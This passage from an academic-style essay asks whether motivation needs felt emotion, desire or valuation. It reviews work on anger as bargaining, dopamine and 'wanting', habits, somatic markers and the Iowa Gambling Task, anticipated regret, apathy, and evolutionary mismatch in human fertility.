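She is also quick to believe that she is in danger. Suppose there is a 98 per cent chance that no leopard is in a tree. If walking under the tree safely has a value of 1 because it saves her a detour, and meeting a leopard has a value of −1,000, then the expected value of walking under the tree is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 1,000, or about −19. She should therefore act as if a leopard were there, even though there almost certainly isn't one.

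This resembles Frijda's view that an emotion is a readiness to act that takes priority over other things. But Tooby and Cosmides include changes in perception, memory and inference as parts of the emotion itself, so they don't see emotion and cognition as competing. They also don't require a feeling. On their account, someone whose programs are all arranged for fear is afraid, even if she sincerely denies it. Cosmides and Tooby had already defined emotions this way in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions* (2000). They added that these programs do what worked on average for our ancestors, whatever the consequences now, and don't work out what would be best.

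Tooby and Cosmides can allow for the variety that Barrett points to, because they suspect that "fear" covers several programs, each of which can lead to different actions depending on the threat. Moors's worry about broad tendencies also applies to their view, unless they specify in advance the situation and the changes it should produce.

Tooby and Cosmides's definition also covers the malaise of someone with an infection, because it keeps her still and saves energy for her immune system. They suggest that even coma might count, since it stops a badly injured person from moving, though most people would say that a patient in a coma has no emotions. The kind of program they describe may be real and important, but it is broader than what people usually mean by "emotion".

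Tooby and Cosmides think that other emotions mainly change stored values. For example, a hunter-gatherer might keep most of her meat because she thinks her sister has enough, then discover that her sister is starving. Guilt makes her stop and feel awful. They think this pause is useful, even though her sister needs food, because her brain is using the new information to correct how it weighs her sister's welfare against her own.

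### Anger as bargaining

If people carry welfare weights for one another, you would benefit from raising the weight that others give to your welfare. Tooby and colleagues propose that anger evolved to do this. An angry person bargains for better treatment by threatening to stop cooperating or to do harm.

Suppose a colleague ruins your scarf by wiping ketchup off his face with it. He gains 1 and you lose 4. By the rule for selfish actions, he would do this only if his weight for you were below 1/4. If you expected a weight of 1/2, you get angry. Now suppose he ruins the scarf by using it as a tourniquet on his bleeding child, and gains 24. You still lose 4, but he would have done this even if his weight for you were nearly 6, so you have no reason to be angry. The theory therefore predicts that, for the same loss, people will be angrier when the other person gained less from it.

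It also predicts what angry people will say. You tell your colleague how much the scarf meant to you, ask whether he realised it was yours, and remind him of everything you have done for him. If he sincerely apologises, he is in effect agreeing to give your welfare more weight, and your anger should fade. If he refuses, you threaten to stop helping him, and eventually you care less about his welfare too. Threats of violence should be more common between people who don't cooperate, especially from those strong enough to carry them out.

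When you're angry, you may only want the other person to admit what he did, or want to hurt him, without trying to change anyone's weights. These wants belong to the proximate explanation of anger, while bargaining is the ultimate explanation.

In experiments by Aaron Sell and his colleagues, participants were less angry when they imagined someone harming them to gain a large amount of money than when the same harm gained the person only a small amount. Sell and his colleagues also found that men who could lift more at the gym were more prone to anger, felt more entitled to get their way and got it more often. Stronger men also had more faith in force to settle disputes between countries, where their own muscles could make no difference. The researchers say they predicted this, reasoning that men's attitudes to conflict evolved in small groups where one man's strength mattered.

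These results fit the theory, but Tooby and colleagues only summarise them, from papers not yet published and the dissertation of Sell, one of the chapter's authors. Other theories could also explain them. Most people think that ruining a scarf to save a child is justified, so anyone who thinks that anger involves a judgement of blame would expect the first result. Strong men could have learned as boys that losing their temper works, and applied the lesson to foreign policy without noticing that it no longer holds. It would help to know whether men become angrier soon after they gain strength, before they could learn that anger works. The predictions about what people say in arguments are more distinctive, but the team had confirmed only some of them by 2008.

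Private anger is harder to explain as bargaining. If Jane tears up Joan's photo and nobody finds out, that gives Joan no reason to treat Jane better. Tooby and colleagues point out that people can be intensely frustrated when they can't confront the person they are angry with, which makes sense if anger evolved for confrontation. That explains why Jane wants to shout at Joan, but it doesn't explain why she would get any satisfaction from gouging out the eyes in a picture.

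## Can people want and choose without feeling?

People sometimes badly want to do things they don't enjoy. Jane, for example, may get no satisfaction from gouging out the eyes in Joan's picture. People also sometimes choose well without any feeling they could report. Such cases count against the felt-emotion claim, but not necessarily against the valuation claim or the desire claim, since a valuation or a desire need not be felt. Imagined examples don't show how often wanting and feeling occur separately, but researchers have looked for this separation in rats, in people with brain damage and in students playing cards for toy money.

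### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical some brain cells use to signal to others, produced pleasure. Kent Berridge agreed, and in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* he recalls believing that wanting something and liking it necessarily went together, until his experiments on rats changed his mind.

Facial reactions to taste can indicate pleasure in animals that can't talk. Babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and rats do much the same. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments in which researchers used a nerve poison to remove 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine from two regions deep in rats' brains. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when the experimenters put a sweet solution into their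 mouths, they licked their lips like normal rats. They could also learn to dislike the taste, after which they gaped and shook their heads at it.

Berridge concluded that rats need dopamine to "want" a reward but not to like it. He uses "wanting", in quotation marks, for a pull towards a reward, or towards a cue that predicts one, which the animal or person need not be aware of. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* contrasts this with ordinary wanting, which has a definite aim that a person could state.

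Dopamine also matters for movement, so perhaps the rats wanted food but couldn't get themselves going. The opposite experiment and studies of people help to answer this objection. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued and ate more food but didn't lick their lips any more than before. Drugs that suppress dopamine lower how much people say they want a reward, but not how much they say they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting any. People's ratings also matter because a rat's lip-licking could be a reflex with no pleasure behind it.

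Another objection comes from Edmund Rolls's theory, set out in a 2025 review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*. Rolls thinks that when genes make something a reward, they make the animal both work for it and respond emotionally when it arrives, because it would be wasteful for evolution to specify the same goal twice. Wanting and liking would then normally go together, and separate mainly when a drug, an injury or a disease disturbs the dopamine system. He may well be right about ordinary life, but the felt-emotion claim is about every action, so even unusual cases count against it.

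Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson care most about the case of addiction. They argue that repeated bouts of drug use can make some people's dopamine systems more reactive to drugs and to anything associated with them. The change can last for months or years after someone stops. The sight of a pipe then triggers strong "wanting", although the drug gives no more pleasure than before and perhaps less. Most people who try drugs don't reach this point. Between 25 and 40 per cent of those who try heroin become addicted, and under 4 per cent of those who take prescribed opioids for pain develop a problem.

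Robinson and Berridge point out that many people with an addiction relapse long after withdrawal has ended and without being in distress. They accept that people also take drugs to escape the misery of withdrawal, which is the older explanation, and in those cases people are acting to end a bad feeling. Feelings of craving are also common. In one meta-analysis they discuss, a one-unit rise in measures of craving and of response to drug cues more than doubled the odds of later drug use.

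In their most striking example, cocaine users chose the drug without craving it. The users could press either of two buttons for an infusion. On one day, one button delivered salt water and the other a dose of cocaine so low that the users noticed nothing and their heart and circulation showed no detectable change. They told the researchers that both buttons were worthless, yet they pressed the cocaine button more often. Many insisted that they had sampled both equally. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they took to be a placebo, but didn't work for an actual placebo.

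The users may have felt something too faint to mention. If they didn't, people can pursue something without a felt emotion or any pleasure they can detect. The result fits the thin version of the desire claim, since the users were disposed to bring about infusions of cocaine. It fits poorly with Sinhababu's view that people feel pleasure when something they want comes to seem more likely. It is compatible with the valuation claim only if "wanting" counts as valuing, which is hard to accept when the person says that the button is worthless. *Wanting what hurts*, a report of experiments from 2025, makes this even harder to accept. Stimulating neurons in the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, made rats attracted to something that hurt them.

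### Prediction errors

Many neuroscientists think that dopamine also has a part in learning. Suppose you try a new café expecting lunch to be worth 4 on some scale, and it turns out to be worth 10. The reward prediction error is what you received minus what you expected:

10 − 4 = +6

A learner can use the error to correct its estimate. If it moves the estimate halfway towards what it received, the new estimate is 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7. If the second lunch is just as good, the error is +3 and the estimate rises to 8.5. If the café is then closed and the learner gets nothing, the error is −8.5 and the estimate falls to 4.25. With enough good lunches, the estimate would approach 10 and the error would approach 0, even though the food would be as good as before.

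Dopamine seems to behave much like this error. According to a review from June 2026, *Progressing from Simple to Multidimensional Models Towards a Biopsychosocial Framework of Addiction*, the dopamine response at first follows unexpected rewards and later shifts to cues that predict them. In the example, the response would come when you saw the café's sign, not when you ate. Lunch would presumably still taste good, which is another reason to doubt that dopamine is pleasure.

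Researchers disagree about whether the dopamine response to a cue simply reflects the prediction that a reward is coming or makes the cue itself attractive, as Berridge thinks. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a review from April 2026, discusses rats that learn that a cue comes before food. Some, called sign-trackers, approach the cue, while others, called goal-trackers, go to the place where the food will arrive. Both groups have learned what the cue predicts, but the dopamine response shifts to the cue only in sign-trackers. Blocking dopamine stops rats from learning to approach the cue, but they can still learn to go to the food.

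The review presents this as support for Berridge, and the result does make it hard to believe that the dopamine response is just a prediction. But goal-trackers may learn what the signal means in some other way, in which case dopamine could still carry a prediction error in the rats that use it to learn. Each account could be right about part of what dopamine does.

A program could follow the same rule without feeling anything, so the fact that brains seem to use it doesn't support the felt-emotion claim. It does support a limited version of the valuation claim, because a creature that learns this way has to store how good each outcome is likely to be. The rule doesn't explain why lunch is worth 10 in the first place. The error changes what you will do the next time you are hungry, but it is not itself a motive.

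The arithmetic happens to match Sinhababu's rule about pleasure. If the mother values milk at 10, finding a full carton gives an error of +5 if she had thought the chance was 50 per cent, and +1 if she had thought it was 90 per cent. Sinhababu predicts the same five-to-one ratio in her pleasure. But if Berridge is right, the dopamine that carries the error doesn't make her feel pleased, so on Sinhababu's account some other part of the brain must produce the pleasure.

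### How to tell a goal from a habit

A rat presses a lever and food drops out. It may be pressing because it expects food and wants some, or just because the sight of the lever now triggers pressing. Researchers can find out which with the kind of test that Moors relies on, in which they change how much the rat values the food. *Investigating habits* and *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describe the usual procedure:

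1. The rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. The experimenters pair the pellets with an injection that makes the rat ill, so that it comes to dislike them. A control group goes through the same thing with a different food.
3. The rat goes back to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

The food is off in step 3 to rule out a simpler explanation. If pellets still came, the rat might press less simply because each press now brought something nasty. With no pellets, it can press less only by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad.

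After moderate training, rats that have learned to dislike the pellets press less than the control group, so their pressing was goal-directed. After extensive training, the difference disappears. These rats keep pressing for food they no longer value, which researchers call a habit.

*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes two variations. In the first, a rat learns to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sugar water, and then eats pellets until it is full. If it then presses less but keeps pulling the chain, we know it isn't just tired or unwell. In the second, the experimenters give the rat pellets whether or not it presses. A rat that presses in order to get pellets should then press less, because pressing no longer affects whether it gets them.

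In the original experiment, by Christopher Adams, the rats experienced the food in its devalued state before the test. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine call what rats learn from this experience "incentive learning". They argue that a rat that has been ill may not yet know that it dislikes the pellets. It still assigns them their old, high value, so it may keep pressing until it tries one and finds it disgusting. Similarly, a rat that has eaten a certain food only when full hasn't learned how good that food is to a hungry rat, so making it hungry need not make it work any harder for it.

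Something similar can happen to people. Suppose you eat a prawn curry, are sick that night and blame a virus. A month later you cheerfully order the same curry, but when it is in front of you, you discover that you can't face it, and after that you won't order it again.

If Dickinson and Balleine are right, affect has an important role in goal-directed action, but mostly before the choice. The rat's disgust, which may or may not be conscious, sets a value that can guide later choices after the disgust has gone. This supports the valuation claim for goal-directed action without supporting the felt-emotion claim. It is also some evidence for the Humean view that knowing the facts isn't enough to motivate action, because the rat's knowledge of what the lever does stays the same and it stops pressing only when the value changes.

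A cognitivist can point out that people don't always need the experience. A mother who hears on the news that a batch of baby milk is contaminated will throw it away without tasting it. She may have wanted all along to keep the baby from getting ill, in which case the news only changed her belief about how to do that. But we can't learn from rats whether people also change what they value for its own sake when given a reason.

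Habits look like a problem for the valuation claim, since the overtrained rat works for food it no longer values. One could save the claim by replying that a habit, like the mother's walk towards the empty nursery, isn't really an action, but this would narrow the claim.

Habits are also harder to demonstrate than researchers once thought. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if the procedure doesn't lower the outcome's value enough, goal-directed actions will look like habits. Someone who has just eaten a bar of chocolate, for example, may still want more. Robinson and Berridge add that persistence shows only that an action isn't goal-directed. A rat could also persist because its "wanting" has become excessive. They doubt that habit explains much of addiction, because people with addictions often have to plan new ways to find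 money, a dealer and an excuse every day.

### Bodily signals and the gambling task

Antonio Damasio, a neurologist, studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Their intelligence was largely intact, but their emotional reactions were weak and they made bad decisions in their lives. He proposed that somatic markers help healthy people decide. These are bodily states that experience has linked to options and that mark them as good or bad. When you consider lending money to a cousin who has never paid you back, your stomach may tighten before you have thought it through. *Unconscious knowledge* explains that the brain can also re-create the signal without involving the body, which Damasio calls the "as-if body loop".

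Damasio and his colleagues tested the idea with the Iowa Gambling Task. Players start with a loan of $2,000 in toy money and pick cards one at a time from four decks. They win money on every card, but on some cards they also lose money. The table shows the first ten cards of each deck.

| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, of $150 to $350 | −$250 |
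| B | $100 | one, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one, of $250 | +$250 |

The game ends after 100 cards, though players don't know that. The experimenters measured the electrical conductance of each player's skin, which rises when people sweat slightly, during the five seconds before each choice. They also paused the game after 20 cards, and every ten cards after that, to ask players what they knew and how they felt about it.

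Healthy players began to sweat more before picking from the bad decks and came to prefer the good ones. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues claimed in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997) that both changes began before the players knew which decks were good. On average, players had a hunch by about the 50th card and a clear understanding by about the 80th. The patients never developed this sweating response and kept picking from the bad decks, several of them even after they had worked out which decks were bad.

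Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that players knew more than the vague questions had brought out. They asked 20 students the original questions and another 20 a much more detailed set. The second group had to rate each deck, name the one they would stick with and estimate what a deck paid, how often it lost and how much. From these answers the researchers could calculate what a player should expect from each card:

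expected result = win − (losses in ten cards ÷ 10) × average loss

A player who understood deck B perfectly would get 100 − (1 ÷ 10) × 1,250 = −25, a loss of $25 a card.

Maia and McClelland counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had paid that player best so far. This matters because the bad decks look good at first, and deck B has no losses until its ninth card. From the first questions onwards, most players could identify a good deck, and they identified good decks more reliably than they chose them. Nearly all who chose well could also give figures that justified their choice. Apart from one student who seemed to be choosing at random, only one player chose well without such figures, and she could explain in words what was wrong with the other decks.

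Being able to report something when asked doesn't show that you used it. Maia and McClelland accept this, and claim only that the players' behaviour can be explained without unconscious signals. They also didn't measure sweating. In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that their theory had never depended on players being ignorant. For them, the question is whether an emotional signal, conscious or not, helps people use what they know. This seems a fair account of the theory in general, but the title of their 1997 paper makes a stronger claim, which has little support given the results of the new questionnaire.

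The sweating is ambiguous too. In the original game, the bad decks also had the most variable results. When Tomb and colleagues altered the decks so that the good ones varied most, players sweated more before picking from the good decks, so the sweating may have been a response to risk. The Iowa team suggested that it reflected a bad feeling in one game and a good feeling in the other, but then players would need another signal to tell the two apart. It is also unclear whether the sweating distinguished the decks before players knew which were good. In a rejoinder, Maia and McClelland (2005) reported that at least 80 per cent of their players knew by the 50th card that the $50 decks were the good ones. They found no statistically significant evidence in the original study that the sweating differed between decks before that point.

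Neither team paid much attention to deck B. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, counted how often the students chose each deck. Those who got the original questions took 27 of their 100 cards from deck B and about 14 from deck A, although the two decks lose the same amount in the long run. Those who got the detailed questions took about 22 from deck B and 14.5 from deck A. Players seem to like a deck that nearly always wins, which is hard to explain if either their bodies or their knowledge were tracking long-run losses. Chiu and colleagues also suggest that there may be no foresighted strategy under uncertainty, but that is too strong, since both groups took about 60 per cent of their cards from the good decks.

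The patients are Damasio's best evidence. They could say which decks were bad but still picked from them. Maia and McClelland think the patients have trouble changing course. The bad $100 decks start well, so every player has to get over an early preference for them, and patients with this kind of damage are slow to switch even in much simpler tasks. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, the patients did about as well as anyone else. If the patients lacked a signal that people need to choose well under uncertainty, they should have done badly with the reordered decks too.

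Bechara and colleagues replied that changing course needs a "stop" signal, and that this signal is a somatic marker. They also asked why, if knowledge makes people sweat, patients who knew which decks were bad didn't sweat. Maia and McClelland answered that the brain damage could have cut the links from knowledge to both sweating and choice. The damaged region connects directly to an area that helps select actions, so the signal need not pass through the body. The shuffled decks seem to me to limit the theory considerably, though somatic markers might still help people abandon something that used to work.

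Even if Damasio's theory were entirely correct, it would not establish the felt-emotion claim, because it allows somatic markers to be unconscious. It would support a version of the valuation claim in which a bodily reaction, or the brain's copy of one, does some of the valuing. The patients also picked 100 cards like everyone else and were evidently attracted by the larger wins, so whatever they lacked was necessary for choosing well but not for being motivated.

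### Acting on feelings that haven't happened yet

Roy Baumeister and his colleagues think most theories have the timing of emotion wrong. In *How Emotion Shapes Behavior* (Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues, 2007), they imagine an early human who meets a predator. If conscious fear had to come first, he would recognise the animal, judge it dangerous, become aroused, notice his arousal as fear, and only then run. They estimate this would take at least seconds, and more likely minutes. A quick sense that the animal is bad would take perhaps a tenth of a second, so he could be running before he felt afraid.

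They think the fear is mainly useful afterwards. It makes him go over what happened and attaches a bad feeling to the meadow where he met the animal, so that he avoids the place next time. People also learn which actions lead to which emotions, and then choose their actions to have or avoid those emotions. A mother lying in bed may feel no guilt but expect to feel dreadful tomorrow if she leaves the baby hungry.

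Theorists such as Frijda could object that this argument applies only to conscious feeling. If fear is a readiness to act, it can start well before the person notices it. But the felt-emotion claim is about conscious feeling.

C. Nathan DeWall, one of Baumeister's co-authors, and his colleagues later compared the two ideas in a meta-analysis, *How Often Does Currently Felt Emotion Predict Social Behavior and Judgment?* (2016). They found statistically significant results in 22 per cent of tests of whether current emotions affected behaviour or judgement, and in 87 per cent of tests of anticipated emotion.

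The gap is large, but it reflects how often researchers found an effect, not how big the effects were. A small study can easily miss a real effect. If current emotion had no influence, only about 5 per cent of tests should be significant by chance, so 22 per cent suggests that it sometimes has one. There were also few tests of anticipated emotion, and researchers may have been less likely to publish those that found no effect.

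Other meta-analyses do report effect sizes. *Anticipated regret and health behavior* (Brewer, DeFrank and Gilkey) combined 81 studies of 45,618 people. The more people expected to regret not doing something for their health, the more they intended to do it (a correlation of 0.50) and the more they did it (0.29, which accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in behaviour). *Advantages of Anticipated Emotions over Anticipatory Emotions and Cognitions in Health Decisions* (Xu and Guo, 2019) found correlations of 0.38 with intentions and 0.48 with behaviour, but from only ten studies.

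These correlations don't show that expecting regret makes people act. Someone who badly wants to stay healthy will go for a check-up and expect to regret missing it, so the expected regret might only be a sign of the desire. Similarly, a mother may expect to feel guilty about not feeding her baby because she wants the baby to eat, so her expectation doesn't show that she feeds the baby to avoid guilt.

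*Differentiating anticipated and anticipatory emotions and their sensitivity to depressive symptoms* (Clayton McClure et al.) distinguishes how people expect to feel when something happens from how they feel now when they think about it. Participants with more depressive symptoms had weaker feelings now, but expected much the same feelings later as other participants. If expected feelings were enough to motivate people, depression should have little effect on motivation. How people feel now about the future may therefore matter more than Baumeister suggests, although the study measured feelings about imagined events and not what people went on to do.

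People also tend to expect stronger emotions than they end up feeling. *Predicted and Remembered Emotion* describes people who could take a genetic test for a serious but treatable disease. Those who expected to be more devastated by bad news were less willing to get their results. If that expectation put them off, they were acting on an emotion they didn't yet feel and might never have felt.

An expected emotion is a belief about the future, so these results count against the felt-emotion claim. They fit the desire claim very well, because someone who believes that going to the doctor will spare her regret, and who wants to avoid regret, has the belief and the desire that Humeans say she needs. She also values one future feeling over another, as the valuation claim requires.

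### When motivation disappears

In *Apathy in Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, Totuk and Şahin (2025) describe apathy as reduced motivation and goal-directed behaviour, and find it in conditions including Alzheimer's disease and multiple sclerosis. A man who used to garden every day might sit in a chair all morning and say he can't be bothered, though he isn't obviously unhappy.

Clinicians don't agree on the boundaries of apathy. *Redefining Non-Motor Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease* (2025) describes it as a lack of motivation independent of mood and reports it in 40 to 52 per cent of people with Parkinson's. *Neuropsychiatric disorders in Parkinson's disease* (2025) counts depression as one of apathy's four forms. A 2026 review, *Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Managing Apathy in Older Adults with Neurocognitive Disorders*, reports apathy in about 20 per cent of people with Parkinson's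 and adds that no treatment is established for apathy in neurocognitive disorders.

The reviews broadly agree that apathy has several forms. Some patients have blunted emotions. Others lose interest in ideas or have trouble planning, and others seem unable to start anything without prompting. *Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* (2026) links apathy to low mood, fatigue and thinking problems, and reports that 90 per cent of its apathetic participants were also tired and sleepy. Blunted emotion doesn't seem to cause every case of apathy, as it should if emotion were the only source of motivation.

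This is evidence that emotion isn't sufficient for action, but it is only weak evidence about whether emotion is necessary. Testing that would require studying people whose emotions are blunted but who carry on much as before. Studies of apathy are unlikely to include them, because doctors diagnose apathy only in people who have become less active.

Apathy also complicates the case of a depressed mother who judges that she ought to feed her baby but doesn't move. Le Heron and colleagues, whose work appears in *The Correlation Between Apathy and the Efficacy of Rehabilitation* (2026), divide motivated behaviour into starting an action, keeping it going and learning from the result what it was worth. A mother who had trouble only with starting might feed the baby once her partner had got her out of bed. If she had trouble keeping going, she might warm the milk and leave it on the counter. If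 she couldn't learn from results, the baby's contented sleep after last night's feed wouldn't make her any readier to get up tonight. In the first two cases, she could value the baby's welfare as much as ever and want it fed, but still not feed it. Apathy is therefore consistent with the claim that action needs a desire or a valuation, but it shows that having one may not be enough.

The same review describes a study by Gilmour and colleagues in which apathetic people with Parkinson's had less activity in the left ventromedial prefrontal cortex while making choices based on value. Damasio's patients had damage in that region but kept picking cards, though badly. Low activity there is therefore unlikely to fully explain why apathetic people stop acting.

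## Do people pursue reproduction, or only what once led to it?

The anthropologist Donald Symons, along with Tooby and Cosmides, thinks human motives can be out of date, somewhat as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer values. People want sex, sweet food and status because wanting such things helped their ancestors leave descendants, and they still want them in places where this no longer helps. Human behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour varies with circumstances, think people adjust much better and expect them to act roughly as if they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness.

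### The case for flexible minds

The biologist Austin Hughes thought people can read their social situation, work out with reasonable certainty what would maximise their inclusive fitness, and do it. Robin Dunbar suggested that social behaviour varies within a species because its members apply a single rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", in different surroundings. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) quote both as examples of the view they reject.

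Paul Turke, following Richard Alexander, proposed that people can imagine how several courses of action would turn out and choose the best. He thought this ability, though not perfectly general, was general enough to keep modern behaviour close to what maximises fitness. Most behavioural ecologists don't claim that anyone thinks about genes while doing this.

Behavioural ecologists don't expect people to have as many babies as possible either. Mace, in *When not to have another baby*, points out that a "Darwinian demon" that bred at the maximum rate would not succeed in the real world. Suppose a farmer has enough land to set up three children. If he has eight, he divides the land into useless strips, and only two of them can afford to marry. If those two have three children each, he has six grandchildren. If he has only three children, and each inherits a decent farm and has three children,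 he has nine. So a small family is a problem for behavioural ecology only if it is too small to maximise descendants over the long run.

### The argument from past environments

Tooby and Cosmides argue roughly as follows:

1. A person gets her genes at conception. Selection acted on her ancestors, and it could not foresee the conditions she would meet.
2. So the descendants an action will bring her can't explain why she does it. The explanation has to be some mechanism she inherited, together with her surroundings.
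3. The mechanism responds to cues, which are things she can detect and which tended to go with reproductive success among her ancestors.
4. When surroundings change, a cue can stop going with reproductive success, but the mechanism still responds to it.
5. So people's behaviour raises their fitness today only as far as their surroundings still resemble ancestral ones in the ways that matter to the mechanism.

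Biologists call the situation in step 4 a mismatch. Saccharin, for example, tastes like something nutritious and isn't.

The two approaches lead researchers to ask different questions about the same facts. For example, unrelated children who shared a nursery on an Israeli kibbutz seldom married each other. A researcher explaining this by its present effects would ask how avoiding nursery-mates leads to more descendants. Tooby and Cosmides give an example of a possible answer: strangers may be easier to manipulate than people who have known you since infancy. Their own explanation is that growing up together is a cue that two people are siblings, and the kibbutz produced this cue among children who weren't. This explanation doesn't depend on whether the avoidance raises anyone's fitness now.

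Step 2 is hard to deny, because an action's effects come after it. The five steps show that mismatch is possible, but not how much of it there is, so a behavioural ecologist can accept them all and still hold that the inherited mechanisms are flexible enough to cope with most of modern life. Tooby and Cosmides agree that many modern behaviours are probably adaptive and that each has to be examined separately.

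The growth of the human population doesn't show that people pursue reproduction itself. It rose from about five million to five billion in ten thousand years, so people have been reproducing successfully. But Tooby and Cosmides think that better food production and medicine account for most or all of the increase. These could have raised the total even if most of our evolved mechanisms were misfiring.

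### Why "maximise fitness" wouldn't work as an instruction

Tooby and Cosmides think that no mechanism could follow a general instruction to maximise fitness in every environment, although such an instruction might seem the best possible adaptation if selection always rewarded fitness.

One reason is that nobody can observe the fitness effects of an action when deciding whether to take it. A woman who shares her food with a neighbour won't find out for decades whether this gave her more grandchildren. She has to rely on something she can detect now, such as whether the neighbour usually returns favours.

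The other reason is that no cue is reliable everywhere. In an ancestral camp, the people you grew up with were probably your siblings, so avoiding sex with them helped prevent inbreeding. On a kibbutz, they are mostly unrelated to you, and in some possible society siblings grow up apart, which makes the people you grew up with the safest partners. A rule that worked in all these places could not use growing up together as a cue. Any other cue would also mislead in some possible environment, and a rule without cues could only choose at random. Learning doesn't avoid the problem, since a learner also needs some cue to tell success from failure.

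This argument shows that no mechanism could maximise fitness in every possible environment, but human ancestors only had to cope with some of them. A person can also aim at something she can't observe, as when she plants oaks for her great-grandchildren to enjoy. In the same way, she could decide to have as many descendants as possible, read some biology and act on it. She would still need narrower ways of recognising food, danger and her own children. So fitness could not be anyone's only instruction, but the argument doesn't rule out wanting descendants as one goal among others.

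Tooby and Cosmides have simpler evidence that most people aren't trying to maximise their descendants. Hutterite families in North America averaged more than ten children, and their method is publicly known. People with that goal would want to copy it, but hardly anyone outside the community has shown any interest.

People seem to pursue many proxies, things that once correlated with reproductive success, rather than one general aim. Biologists have models of why selection would produce proxies, and researchers can use birth rates to test whether people still pursue them when they no longer lead to descendants.

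### Plenty of money and few children

*Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* describes two changes in many populations. In the first, the number of children per mother falls from typically more than five to fewer than three. This decline began in most of Europe in the later nineteenth century and lasted until around 1970. Liu and Lummaa (2013) put its start in African countries only about three decades back. In the second change, women postpone their first child from age 25 or earlier to around 30, and often have fewer than two children.

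Both changes happened while people were getting richer. Most animals have more young when they have more food, so a biologist would at first expect the opposite.

In *Social versus reproductive success* (1986), Daniel Vining reviewed evidence that, within modern urban societies, wealthier and more successful people have fewer children than others. He called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology. The exception to the pattern was people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising, and Vining noted that sociobiologists tended to cite this group.

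Behavioural ecologists have two good replies. Parents who have few children may end up with more descendants later, as the farmer did. There may also be a link between wealth and number of children that the figures don't show, particularly among men.

### Do small families pay off later?

If a child from a small family gets a better education and job, she and her children might each be able to support more children of their own. In a study published in 1995, Hillard Kaplan and his colleagues looked for this effect among men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Men from small families did not achieve greater fitness than men from large ones. The sample was opportunistic, though, and covered only one generation of offspring, so the benefit might have appeared later.

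Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) had much better data in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. They started with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929 and used official registers to find all their registered descendants up to the end of 2009. They also knew how many children these people's parents had and what work the head of the household did.

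They first asked whether children from small families did better in life. The table gives the advantage in standard deviations, adjusted for birthweight, the mother's age and similar factors.

| Outcome for the child | Family of 1–2 children, compared with 7 or more | Parents in higher non-manual work, compared with unskilled manual |
|---|---|---|
| School marks | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Entering university | 0.96 | 1.41 |
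| Family income as an adult | 0.21 | 0.77 |

Small families helped most when the parents were already well off. Most of these advantages lasted in a weaker form to the great-grandchildren.

But they didn't lead to more descendants. Beyond the first generation, people descended from small families were no more likely to survive to 16 or to marry by 40, and they didn't have more children. Cohort members who had more children also had more grandchildren and great-grandchildren, and the relationship was close to a straight line even for the largest families. On average, cohort members had 1.7 children, far below the number that would have maximised their descendants.

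Counting descendants in 2009 would have favoured families who had their children young, so Goodman and colleagues also estimated how many more children each living descendant would have. They multiplied that number by the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member. A granddaughter expected to have two more children, for example, adds 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The sum is the cohort member's estimated long-term fitness, and its correlation with her number of children was 0.84.

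This is strong evidence against the idea that having fewer children leads to more descendants later, but it isn't an experiment. People who have many children may pass on good health or a fondness for large families, so we can't conclude that a couple with two children would have had more great-grandchildren if they had had five. The estimate also leaves out help to relatives other than direct descendants. And Sweden has an unusually generous welfare state. Where poor children often die or can't marry, having fewer children might still lead to more descendants. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* uses church registers to trace the children and grandchildren of Finnish women who lived in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. It reports evidence of a trade-off between how many children these women had and how well the children did.

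A defender of the adaptive view could say, perhaps correctly, that rich lineages would survive a famine or a war that poor ones wouldn't, and that Sweden has had neither since 1915. But if Swedes limit their families because wealth used to protect lineages from such disasters, they are responding to a past environment, as Tooby and Cosmides would expect.

### Rich men, and poor men without children

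The second reply to Vining is stronger. Censuses usually count women's births or the children in a household, and neither reliably measures how many children a man has fathered. Biologists expect the number of children to vary more among men than among women, so a link between wealth and number of children should be easier to find in men.

*Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* reviews many studies of small-scale societies in which people with more wealth or status had more children. For material wealth, this was particularly true of men. The Swedish data show a weak form of the same pattern, where sons of well-off parents had more children than sons of poor parents, mainly because fewer remained childless.

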